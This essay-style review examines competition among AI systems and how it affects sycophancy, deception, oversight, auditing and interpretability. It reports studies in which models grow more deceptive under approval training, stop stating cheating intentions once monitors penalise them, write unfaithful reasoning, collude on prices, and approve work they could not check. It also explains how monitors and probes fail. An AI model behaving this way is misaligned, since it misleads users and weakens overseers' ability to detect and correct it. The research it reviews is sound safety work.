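OpenAI had trouble in 2025 after training a model on short-term approval. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved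 slightly oddly, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, a reason why such ratings might be especially risky. People who rate answers to their own questions may share the mistakes in those questions, whereas independent raters may not. OpenAI's explanation concerned training signals and testing, so the episode is not direct evidence that competitors forced it to flatter. The quick withdrawal does suggest that obvious flattery can harm a company more than it helps.

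### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train models on an audience's approval. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. The models wrote two versions of each message, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

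El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained a model to imitate the versions that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict what the audience would say about both versions. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these percentages measure different things. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3% means the audience preferred the trained model's pitches to the original model's in 56.3% of comparisons. The harms are relative increases, most from low starting rates. Some of the abstract's pairs also combine results from different models or training methods.

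| Task | Gain over an even split | Harm | Rate before and after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | Misrepresentation (Llama, text feedback) | 2.28% to 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9 points (Llama, text feedback) | Disinformation (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 5.70% to 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Elections | same | Populism (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 26.69% to 30.01% | 12.5% |
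| Social media | 7.5 points (Qwen, text feedback) | Disinformation (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.66% to 4.79% | 188.6% |
| Social media | same | Encouraging harmful behaviour (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.60% to 1.86% | 16.3% |

The sales result is weak. An increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In two of El and Zou's three runs of the check, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other run. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under rejection fine-tuning, but its pitches were hardly more popular than before.

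The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much clearer, since it appeared in all three runs. But Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% when it was trained with text feedback. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation again increased on average, by 19.3% and 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%.

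Human participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real people. In these experiments, however, no rival company adapted its own model in response, and no company lost business by staying honest. The results show that training for approval can increase some harms, but not how strongly competition would push companies into such training.

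### How much flattery do users want?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether users prefer a more sycophantic adviser. About 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, and before most decisions they talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for a version told to boost users' confidence in their views.

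Users liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The ordinary chatbot's advice also did more good than most experts expected. It brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

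Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies to see what companies were supplying. Every model supported the user's leaning more than it opposed it. But sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. At the slight upward trend they measured, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more flattering version.

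These findings are evidence against a race towards ever more flattery. They are compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that the market already provides the amount users like. The experiment did not include a chatbot less sycophantic than usual, so it does not show whether a company would lose customers by making its model more candid. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that flattery may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity or self-esteem.

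These results may differ from El and Zou's partly because the AIs worked for different people. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot advised its own user, who had some reason to value good advice. El and Zou's models wrote to persuade audiences on behalf of sellers, candidates and people who wanted attention. Sellers can profit from a false claim if customers don't discover it in time. Competition may therefore restrain flattery by advisers more than deception by sellers.

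### Competing for votes

On the leaderboard LM Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, so companies compete on much the same kind of judgement that trains reward models. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimised for conversation. That version reached second place, but the one Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

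*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models this competition as a game. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding and creative writing to maximise its average win rate minus its costs. Developers that are good at improving the same skills tend to build similar models. If one can improve coding cheaply and another writing, they may specialise, even though both compete on the same leaderboard.

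Raman and colleagues compared the model with LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its margin over the fiftieth by 66%. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind. Each extra 10 points they trailed by in a category predicted 4.8 points more improvement. Some developers still kept their particular strengths and weaknesses throughout. Usage on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, also became less concentrated.

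Models competing for the same votes have become closer in overall performance without becoming interchangeable. Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused these changes. Their categories measure skills, not honesty, so models could have different strengths in coding and writing yet flatter users equally.

### Where the assumptions matter

Bradley-Terry scores represent what each user wants only if the one-principal assumption holds. The Borda result doesn't depend on that assumption, because it describes what the same training does when raters disagree. Shapira and colleagues' account of how optimisation amplifies sycophancy doesn't depend on any of the three assumptions. It depends only on a model's existing answers and their scores, so it would also explain flattery by a monopolist's chatbot.

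Kleine Buening and colleagues allow for many principals but study a single system that all of them must share. Where people can choose between systems, a rater who dislikes one result can use another company's model, so they have less reason to lie. But a company that wants its model to rank higher has more reason to manipulate the votes.

Fair methods for combining preferences depend on the no-selection assumption to stay in use. A laboratory could use medians or collect two comparisons from each rater, but if the resulting model appealed to fewer paying customers, competitors with cruder methods would grow faster.

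The same is true of the remedy Shapira and colleagues propose, which is to subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a user's false belief. In the fleet example, the penalty would be 0.41, the full gap, and the chatbot would keep giving the warning half the time. A company can adopt the penalty by itself if customers don't mind. But if many of them would leave for a more flattering chatbot, the company may keep the penalty only if its competitors have to use one too.

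## Can anyone oversee a market of AI systems?

If the law required every chatbot company to penalise flattery, someone would still have to check that they did. An overseer needs access to what an AI does, time to examine it, a standard for telling good conduct from bad, and the power to intervene. A manager within one company can have all four, but in a market they tend to be divided among different people. For example, a company can read its own AI's records but not its rivals', and a regulator may have the power to stop every AI in an industry but lack the records it needs to decide when to use it.

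Access achieves little if nobody intervenes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public experiment in which four AI agents, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, were organising an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. All four then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stopped it.

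### Checking one AI at a time

The simplest method is for a person to review an AI's decisions. The reviewer must be able to see them, know enough to judge them and have the authority to reverse them, but what usually runs short is time. Suppose a haulage company's AI makes 2,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. In eight hours the reviewer gets through 160, or 8%. If 1% of all decisions contain the same obvious mistake, a random sample of that size will include at least one with probability

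1 − 0.99^160 ≈ 80%.

A small sample can therefore catch a recurring fault within a day or two. A single disastrous decision would escape 92% of the time.

Real reviewers do worse, because their attention slips when they have too much to review. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to trust the machine, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them. One remedy they list is to put known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

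When an AI's work is too difficult for people to judge, a weaker but better-understood model might supervise it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. It closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The method takes little human time and uses the weak model's answers as the standard. However, the overseer must be able to train the stronger model, so usually only that model's developer can use the method.

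A weaker model can also monitor stronger ones without training them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this for markets where agents deal with one another too fast for people to follow, but they think it needs more research before anyone relies on it for systems close to general intelligence.

A monitor may learn more from the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It needs the raw text, a description of what suspicious reasoning looks like, and a way to halt the action in time. The text is an incomplete account of how a model reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Reid and colleagues still consider such text one of the best tools available, partly because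 models have to write down certain steps to solve some tasks.

Developers can make this kind of monitoring unreliable by training models against it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had one model read another's reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. When they penalised suspicious reasoning, the monitored model often kept cheating but stopped writing down its intentions.

Competition adds two difficulties. Reid and colleagues warn that training for performance may push models towards reasoning that is efficient but unreadable. If a model could reach the same answers in a private shorthand at 70% of the cost, a company that insisted on plain English would give up that saving for the sake of safety. Rivals can also learn from a model's reasoning, which gives companies a reason to hide it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage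 as one reason for not showing users the raw reasoning.

### Debate, and debate between rivals

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which two AIs defend opposing answers in short turns and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is whether a company inspected its brakes every month, and the evidence runs to 500 pages. One AI says it did, and the other points to page 212, where the March inspection is missing. A judge who could not read all 500 pages can then decide by reading that page.

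In a debate between two AIs, the judge needs little time and less knowledge than the debaters, but must be able to settle the last point in dispute. Irving and colleagues showed that if both sides argue perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can in theory decide far harder questions by judging a debate than by checking one AI's proof. In their first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when two debating AIs chose them.

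Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) later had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used models as judges on a wider range of tasks, found less consistent benefits where the debaters had no extra information to reveal.

Debate involves two AIs, but a single designer sets their payoffs so that one gains exactly what the other loses. This gives each a reason to expose the other's errors. AIs from rival companies also have interests outside the debate, and these may change what it benefits them to say.

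Suppose a regulator asks two companies' AIs to challenge each other's safety claims, and awards 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. If only one company's AI underestimates brake wear, the other company has a strong incentive to expose the fault, since doing so wins it the debate and some customers. But if both AIs have the fault, exposing it leads to a recall that costs each company 5. The table lists the row company's payoff first.

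| | Other exposes the fault | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Expose the fault | −5, −5 | −4, −6 |
| Stay silent | −6, −4 | 0, 0 |

If one rival stays silent, the other gets 0 by staying silent too and −4 by exposing the fault, so mutual silence is a Nash equilibrium. Without the recall, the rival that exposed the fault would get 1, and mutual silence would no longer be an equilibrium. The regulator could restore the incentive to expose the fault by raising the reward for winning above 5. Otherwise, debate works only for faults the rivals don't share, and companies that build on the same base model will share many.

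In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts described when rivalry is enough. In their model, a decision-maker depends on interested parties that can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Even a naive decision-maker reaches the right decision if, for every wrong one, at least one party would gain by correcting it. In the brake example, other road users would gain, but they have no debater. The regulator could give them one by paying for a third AI that is rewarded only for finding faults.

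Rival companies would also have to accept the same judge. A court can compel them to produce evidence, punish them for lying and enforce its verdict. If each company answered only to its own customers, there could be two verdicts and no way to choose between them.

### A crash with no faulty record

The methods described so far are for finding something wrong in what an AI does or says, but some harms occur without any AI doing or saying anything wrong. Suppose 100 investment funds each use an AI to manage a holding in the same asset, which trades at 100. Each fund has told its AI to sell if the price drops to a certain limit, which is a sensible way to contain losses. The limit is 97 for 20 of the funds, 94 for 30 and 90 for 50. Each sale lowers the price by 0.2.

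Bad news lowers the price from 100 to 97. The first twenty AIs sell, which pushes it down to 93. That is below the next group's limit, so thirty more sell and the price falls to 87. The last fifty then sell and the price ends at 77, so the selling has added 20 to the initial fall of 3.

In every record, an AI received a lawful instruction and sold when the price reached its limit. Reading all hundred records separately would not reveal the danger, which came from how many funds had similar limits. If just ten funds had chosen 97, the price would have stopped at 95 and none of the others would have sold. An overseer with a list of all the limits could have predicted the crash with simple arithmetic. But funds have good reason to hide their limits from one another, since a rival that knew them could deliberately push the price down and then buy cheaply.

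American markets went through something similar on 6 May 2010. According to the official investigation, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, a common way to avoid disturbing the market, but it took no account of price. Fast-trading programs began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. Reid and colleagues estimate that American shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value.

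Economists still disagree about how much that one program mattered, and none of the programs were language models. But the case shows that oversight can be much slower than trading. The worst of the crash lasted minutes, and an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped end it. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. They later ordered exchanges and brokers to report their orders to a single audit trail, and brokers began doing so in 2020, ten years after the crash.

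### Many hands

Even when we know what happened, we may not know who should answer for it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, writing about officials who each contribute a little to a government's decision. Tomašev and colleagues apply the phrase to markets of AI agents.

Suppose a bank fails if the price in the example drops below 80. If any one fund had not sold, the price would still have ended at 77.2 and the bank would have failed. A court that asked whether each fund's sale was necessary for the failure would therefore clear all hundred funds. But if six of the first twenty had not sold, the price would have stopped at 94.2, above the next limit, and the bank would have survived.

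Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons investigators may fail to trace a harm to its cause. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to spot in complete records, or there may have been no decisive step. Better records help with the first two. They conclude that in the third case, investigators can attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a group.

Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law as a way to hold groups responsible, since it makes a firm liable for what its employees do together. This works well for a hundred agents inside one company, but a hundred rival funds do not belong to a single legal entity that could be sued. Courts have occasionally divided liability among separate companies. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed people harmed by the drug DES to claim from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody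 could tell whose pills a particular patient had taken. Under a similar rule, if the bank's failure cost 1,000, each fund would owe 10. That might encourage funds to ask about the market's combined exposure before setting their limits, but it would also penalise ordinary selling, which is useful most of the time.

### Who pays the auditor?

Safety checks cost money and can delay a product. Suppose proper checking adds 3 to the cost of an AI, and customers would pay 5 more for one they knew was safe. A careful company gains 2 if customers can tell its product is safe and loses 3 if they can't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want markets to treat safety certificates as assets that let agents charge more. But if a lax auditor gives the same certificate to an unchecked AI, the careless company selling it keeps the whole 5 and will outgrow the careful one until customers stop trusting certificates.

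Auditors have a reason to be lax when the companies they check choose and pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For about half of the 473 plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their emissions.

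Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. Since the 1970s, the largest have mainly charged bond issuers, not the investors who rely on the ratings. The American commission that investigated the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies had also underestimated how many mortgages could default together, so part of their error was in estimating aggregate risk.

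Ratings can be too generous even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent estimates with normally distributed errors and the issuer publishes only the most favourable, the published estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. More competition between agencies may not help. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

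This is a warning for regulatory markets, an idea Tomašev and colleagues support, in which licensed private auditors compete to check companies. Selection acts on auditors too. If AI companies can pick their auditor, lenient auditors will win more business unless the licensing authority catches them. A policy framework from ARI (2026) would begin with government examiners and add accredited private ones only once their market could resist capture by the industry. The government would always make the final decision. Examiners on a public salary don't need to please clients, but a government would have to compete with AI companies to hire people able to do the work.

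Accounting offers a compromise, in which companies still pay their own auditors but a public board inspects the auditors' work. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from it in consulting fees as in audit fees. Congress responded by creating the board, barring auditors from selling many other services to their clients, and giving independent directors the job of hiring auditors.

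### What the United States and Australia have arranged

Six American companies have taken a first step towards outside audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made with the White House. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

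The companies made these commitments voluntarily, and the audits themselves have no deadline. The auditors also lack a settled standard to judge against. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) points out that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the original accord had no enforcement mechanism. The companies will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did, and the reported terms do not include random assignment of auditors or repeat checks by a public body.

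All the reported commitments concern a company's own models and controls. Duball describes controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and prevent it from hacking other systems. These controls could stop one company's AI from attacking another's, but the reported terms don't cover harm from ordinary dealings between the companies' AIs. A crash like the one in the example could still happen even if all six companies passed their audits.

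An auditor could still ask a developer about interactions, because developers see more of the market than most of their customers do. If forty of the hundred funds ran their AIs on one developer's model, that developer might notice forty sell orders in the same minute. It would not see orders from the other sixty funds, and it may have promised its customers not to look at their data.

The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, deals directly with interactions between agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. The report's predecessor, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), warned that a group of safe agents can be unsafe, but covered only groups controlled by one organisation. The 2026 report also covers agents from several organisations that have agreed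 on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with nobody in charge.

An organisation that runs all the agents can log every step and test the whole system before use. When several organisations take part, each can see only what happens in its own systems. Reid and colleagues suggest that these organisations agree to share incident reports, sign records of what their agents do, test their agents together and monitor the whole population. Such monitoring would have caught the hundred sales. It would need careful design, because a system that showed rival hauliers one another's prices could help them collude. On the open internet, nobody can require any of this, and the infrastructure to monitor whole populations of agents does not yet exist. The report's main advice to companies operating there is to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile.

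The report has no legal force. It identifies gaps that neither individual companies nor voluntary groups can close, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not cover market failures. There may still be time to build what it describes, because the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and most of the agents they let deal with outsiders had narrow tasks.

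### From a sound AI to a sound market

Human review, supervision by weaker models and reading an AI's written reasoning can all expose misbehavior, however many competitors the AI has. Someone using these methods relies on the one-decider assumption only when they infer from an AI's good conduct that the outcome will also be good. The example of the hundred funds shows why that inference can fail.

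The one-principal assumption matters because the standard of judgement depends on whom the reviewer works for. If a hundred haulage owners reviewed their AIs' decisions to lengthen the time between vehicle services, each might approve, because the change was legal and saved money. A reviewer who worked for other road users might reject all hundred. Debate relies on this assumption more heavily, since it needs one judge and one designer whose rewards outweigh anything else the debaters could gain. Debate between rivals remains effective only where their interests conflict.

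Every oversight method depends on the no-selection assumption to remain in use, unless customers reward the method or the law requires it. Slow reviews and readable reasoning both cost money, which a competitor can save by skipping them. Competition may weaken outside audits in two ways, by favouring companies that skimp on safety and auditors that overlook it. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, removes the second problem because companies can't choose a lenient auditor.

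## What can interpretability show about a market?

An auditor who cannot rely on what an AI writes could try to examine how it computes its answers. A language model turns a request into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, since both carry information that is hard to decode.

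### Inside one network

Researchers look for features, which are activation patterns that represent concepts, and for circuits. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes circuits as combining features into algorithms. In a haulage AI, one feature might be active when a lorry is overdue for a service and another when deliveries are running late. A circuit might combine the two into a decision to postpone the service.

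A probe is a simpler tool. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and find the direction w that best separates the two groups. For new activations h, the probe's score is the weighted sum

s = w · h,

and a score above some threshold raises an alarm. A probe can work even if nobody knows which circuit produced the pattern.

The safety argument for interpretability is that a model cannot pursue a goal unless something inside it represents that goal. If researchers find a bad goal, they can retrain or withdraw the model before it does any harm, even if it has behaved perfectly so far. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models trained to turn harmful when a trigger appears. But *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites others' findings that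 deception probes also react to honest text about deception, and that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can escape detection.

### What researchers could read in late 2026

For years, a network's individual neurons seemed too muddled to study. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts.

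In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that much of the field had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary improvements to the design. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computations about as compactly as learned features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled.

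An explanation can be very long even when each part is understandable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

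Neurons are already somewhat useful for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term plan to understand networks completely and now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. The team also investigates incidents to try to establish what a model was computing when it misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*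 (2025) described a similar turn to practical problems by Google DeepMind's team.

### Harms that no model represents

Suppose a port can unload 20 lorries an hour. A hundred haulage AIs see from yesterday's records that nine o'clock was the quietest time, and each sends a lorry to arrive then. The port takes five hours to clear the queue. A researcher who examined the internals of any one of the AIs would find an accurate reading of the records and the goal of keeping the wait short, but no representation of the queue.

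Market selection can cause harm without leaving any trace inside a model. If companies that do less maintenance on their lorries grow faster than the rest, crashes become more common even though every AI's internals stay the same.

Even complete knowledge of each program in a market may not reveal the danger in how they interact. In 2011, two booksellers' programs pushed the price of a biology book on Amazon to more than $23 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times its rival's. Neither rule contains a plan to charge millions, but together they raised prices by about 27% each time both programs updated.

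High prices can also be stable. Suppose two haulage companies serve the same route, and each delivery costs them 6. A hundred customers a day choose the cheaper company, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Both companies charge 10, so each makes a profit of 50 × (10 − 6) = 200 a day. Each company's AI correctly forecasts that the rival will match any price cut the next day.

If one AI cuts its price to 9, its company earns 100 × 3 = 300 on the first day. The rival then matches the cut, and each company earns 150 a day. After three days the first company has earned 600, the same as if it had stayed at 10, and from the fourth day it is worse off. So both AIs stay at 10, and customers keep paying 4 more than a delivery costs.

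Researchers looking inside each AI could find the rival's price, the forecast that the rival will match a price cut, and the goal of earning money for the owner. They would find no plan to collude, because none exists, so a deception probe would have nothing to detect. The forecast keeps the price high, but any competent shopkeeper makes the same forecast. If researchers erased it from one AI, that AI's owner would soon earn 50 a day less. Erasing it from both would help customers, but only by making each AI worse at predicting the market.

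*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to, partly because they expected rivals to retaliate against cuts. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), GPT-5 did the same in a simulated market of three sellers, and its written reasoning accurately reflected which rivals influenced its prices. That study examined text, not activations, but it shows that an accurate account of an agent's reasoning may not reveal a fault. Competition law has long faced the same difficulty with people. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that because nobody can verify how executives come to coordinate, enforcement against tacit collusion targets "conduct, not cognition".

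### Looking inside several agents at once

Some collusion does involve a plan, and researchers have begun to look for it in groups of agents. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) had committees of four agents vote between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents had a private channel and secret instructions to push the worse option. A probe scored each agent. One way to combine the scores is to subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. Scores of 3.1, 2.9, 0.4 and 0.2 would give 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7, which suggests a colluding pair.

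AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. All four open-weight models that Rose and colleagues tested reached 1.00 on committees in subject areas left out of the training.

The researchers then tried the same probes on a blackjack game in which one player secretly told a partner whether the remaining cards were favourable. In one of the codes, a complaint about the weather meant that they were not. The best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet 5, which read the table talk, caught 11 of 20 colluding pairs after seeing examples of collusion on committees and all 20 after seeing examples of card counting.

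Results were weaker on tasks such as sabotaging code or manipulating a share price. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest groups, the best method caught 38% of colluding ones. If one group in a thousand colluded, then among 100,000 groups this method would catch 38 of the 100 colluding groups and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 27 would be genuine.

Mohsin and Rahman doubted that such probes detect a decision to collude. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). They then trained one probe with refusers among its honest examples, and another only on agents that had the same instruction and were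 free to choose.

| Agents to separate | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose not to | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The activations therefore contain some information about the decision. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of the probe trained on free choices detected only 45% of attempts.

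The same researchers also trained a collusive goal into some agents, with no instruction to collude in the text. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the hidden goal in the safety argument. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but the threshold that had given 1% false alarms now flagged 21% of the groups with honestly trained agents. The probe may also have detected traces of the training text instead of the goal.

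Collusion in a market is more likely to arise without instruction, and probes detect that kind poorly. Rose and colleagues had agents review each other's work when a software fault prevented them from checking it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent counted as colluding because it approved work it could not properly check, and the reasoning was explicit in only two of those rounds. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had colluded or shown poor judgement. On other uninstructed episodes, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a program that counted words scored 0.89 because the agents had discussed their collusion openly.

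A method that needs no examples of collusion might handle unexpected cases better. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) translated activations into words that a model was disposed to produce. These included words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluding agents just before they replied, and for 33 of the same agents when their instructions were honest.

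Molinari and Bettineschi's detector looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest of the group. If a pair shares "conceal" at a strength of 0.3 and shares it with the others at only 0.05 on average, the difference is 0.25. If all four agents share "budget" at 0.3, the difference is zero. The detector averaged 0.921 on the committee task, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples. But it requires every agent to run the same model, and its score fell to 0.519 when agents had different roles, as buyers, sellers and brokers do in any market.

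### A few models behind many agents

Interpretability would be more useful for markets if most agents ran on a few base models. A million agents can form about 500 billion pairs, but three base models can form only six, including each model paired with itself. If researchers found that one of the three underestimated brake wear, they would have found a fault shared by hundreds of thousands of agents.

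They could also study how each model responds to prices and use the answer in a model of the whole market. For example, suppose a base model sets its price at 5 + bq, where q is the rival's price. Two companies using that model will end up charging

5 / (1 − b),

which is 10 if b is 0.5 and 25 if b is 0.8. If b is 1 or more, the price never settles. No feature in either AI needs to represent the final price for an economist to calculate it. The booksellers' prices were predictable in the same way to anyone who knew both rules.

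Testers could estimate b without looking inside the model, by showing it different prices. Interpretability would help with conditions they had not tested. Tests with rival prices between 8 and 12 might show that b is 0.5, while examining a circuit might reveal that the model copies any price above 20. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers changed the activations of pricing agents and measured the effect on prices and profits.

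But the response depends on more than the base model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports that small differences in instructions can substantially change how far prices rise above the competitive level. A laboratory estimate of b may therefore be wrong for a company that has written its own instructions, and researchers would need to know how companies use the model.

### Who can look inside?

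All these detectors need activations from every agent in the group. Mohsin and Rahman point out that this rules out systems built on closed models, because customers see only the text they send and receive, not the activations. A developer can inspect its own model, but if two rival hauliers use different developers' models, nobody can inspect both. With open weights, anyone can study the published model, but the activations behind a particular price exist only on the machine that set it, and the company using the model may have retrained it.

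Companies also have reasons to keep activations secret. Activations depend on customers' confidential requests, and they might help a rival copy the model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a whole layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the public interface.

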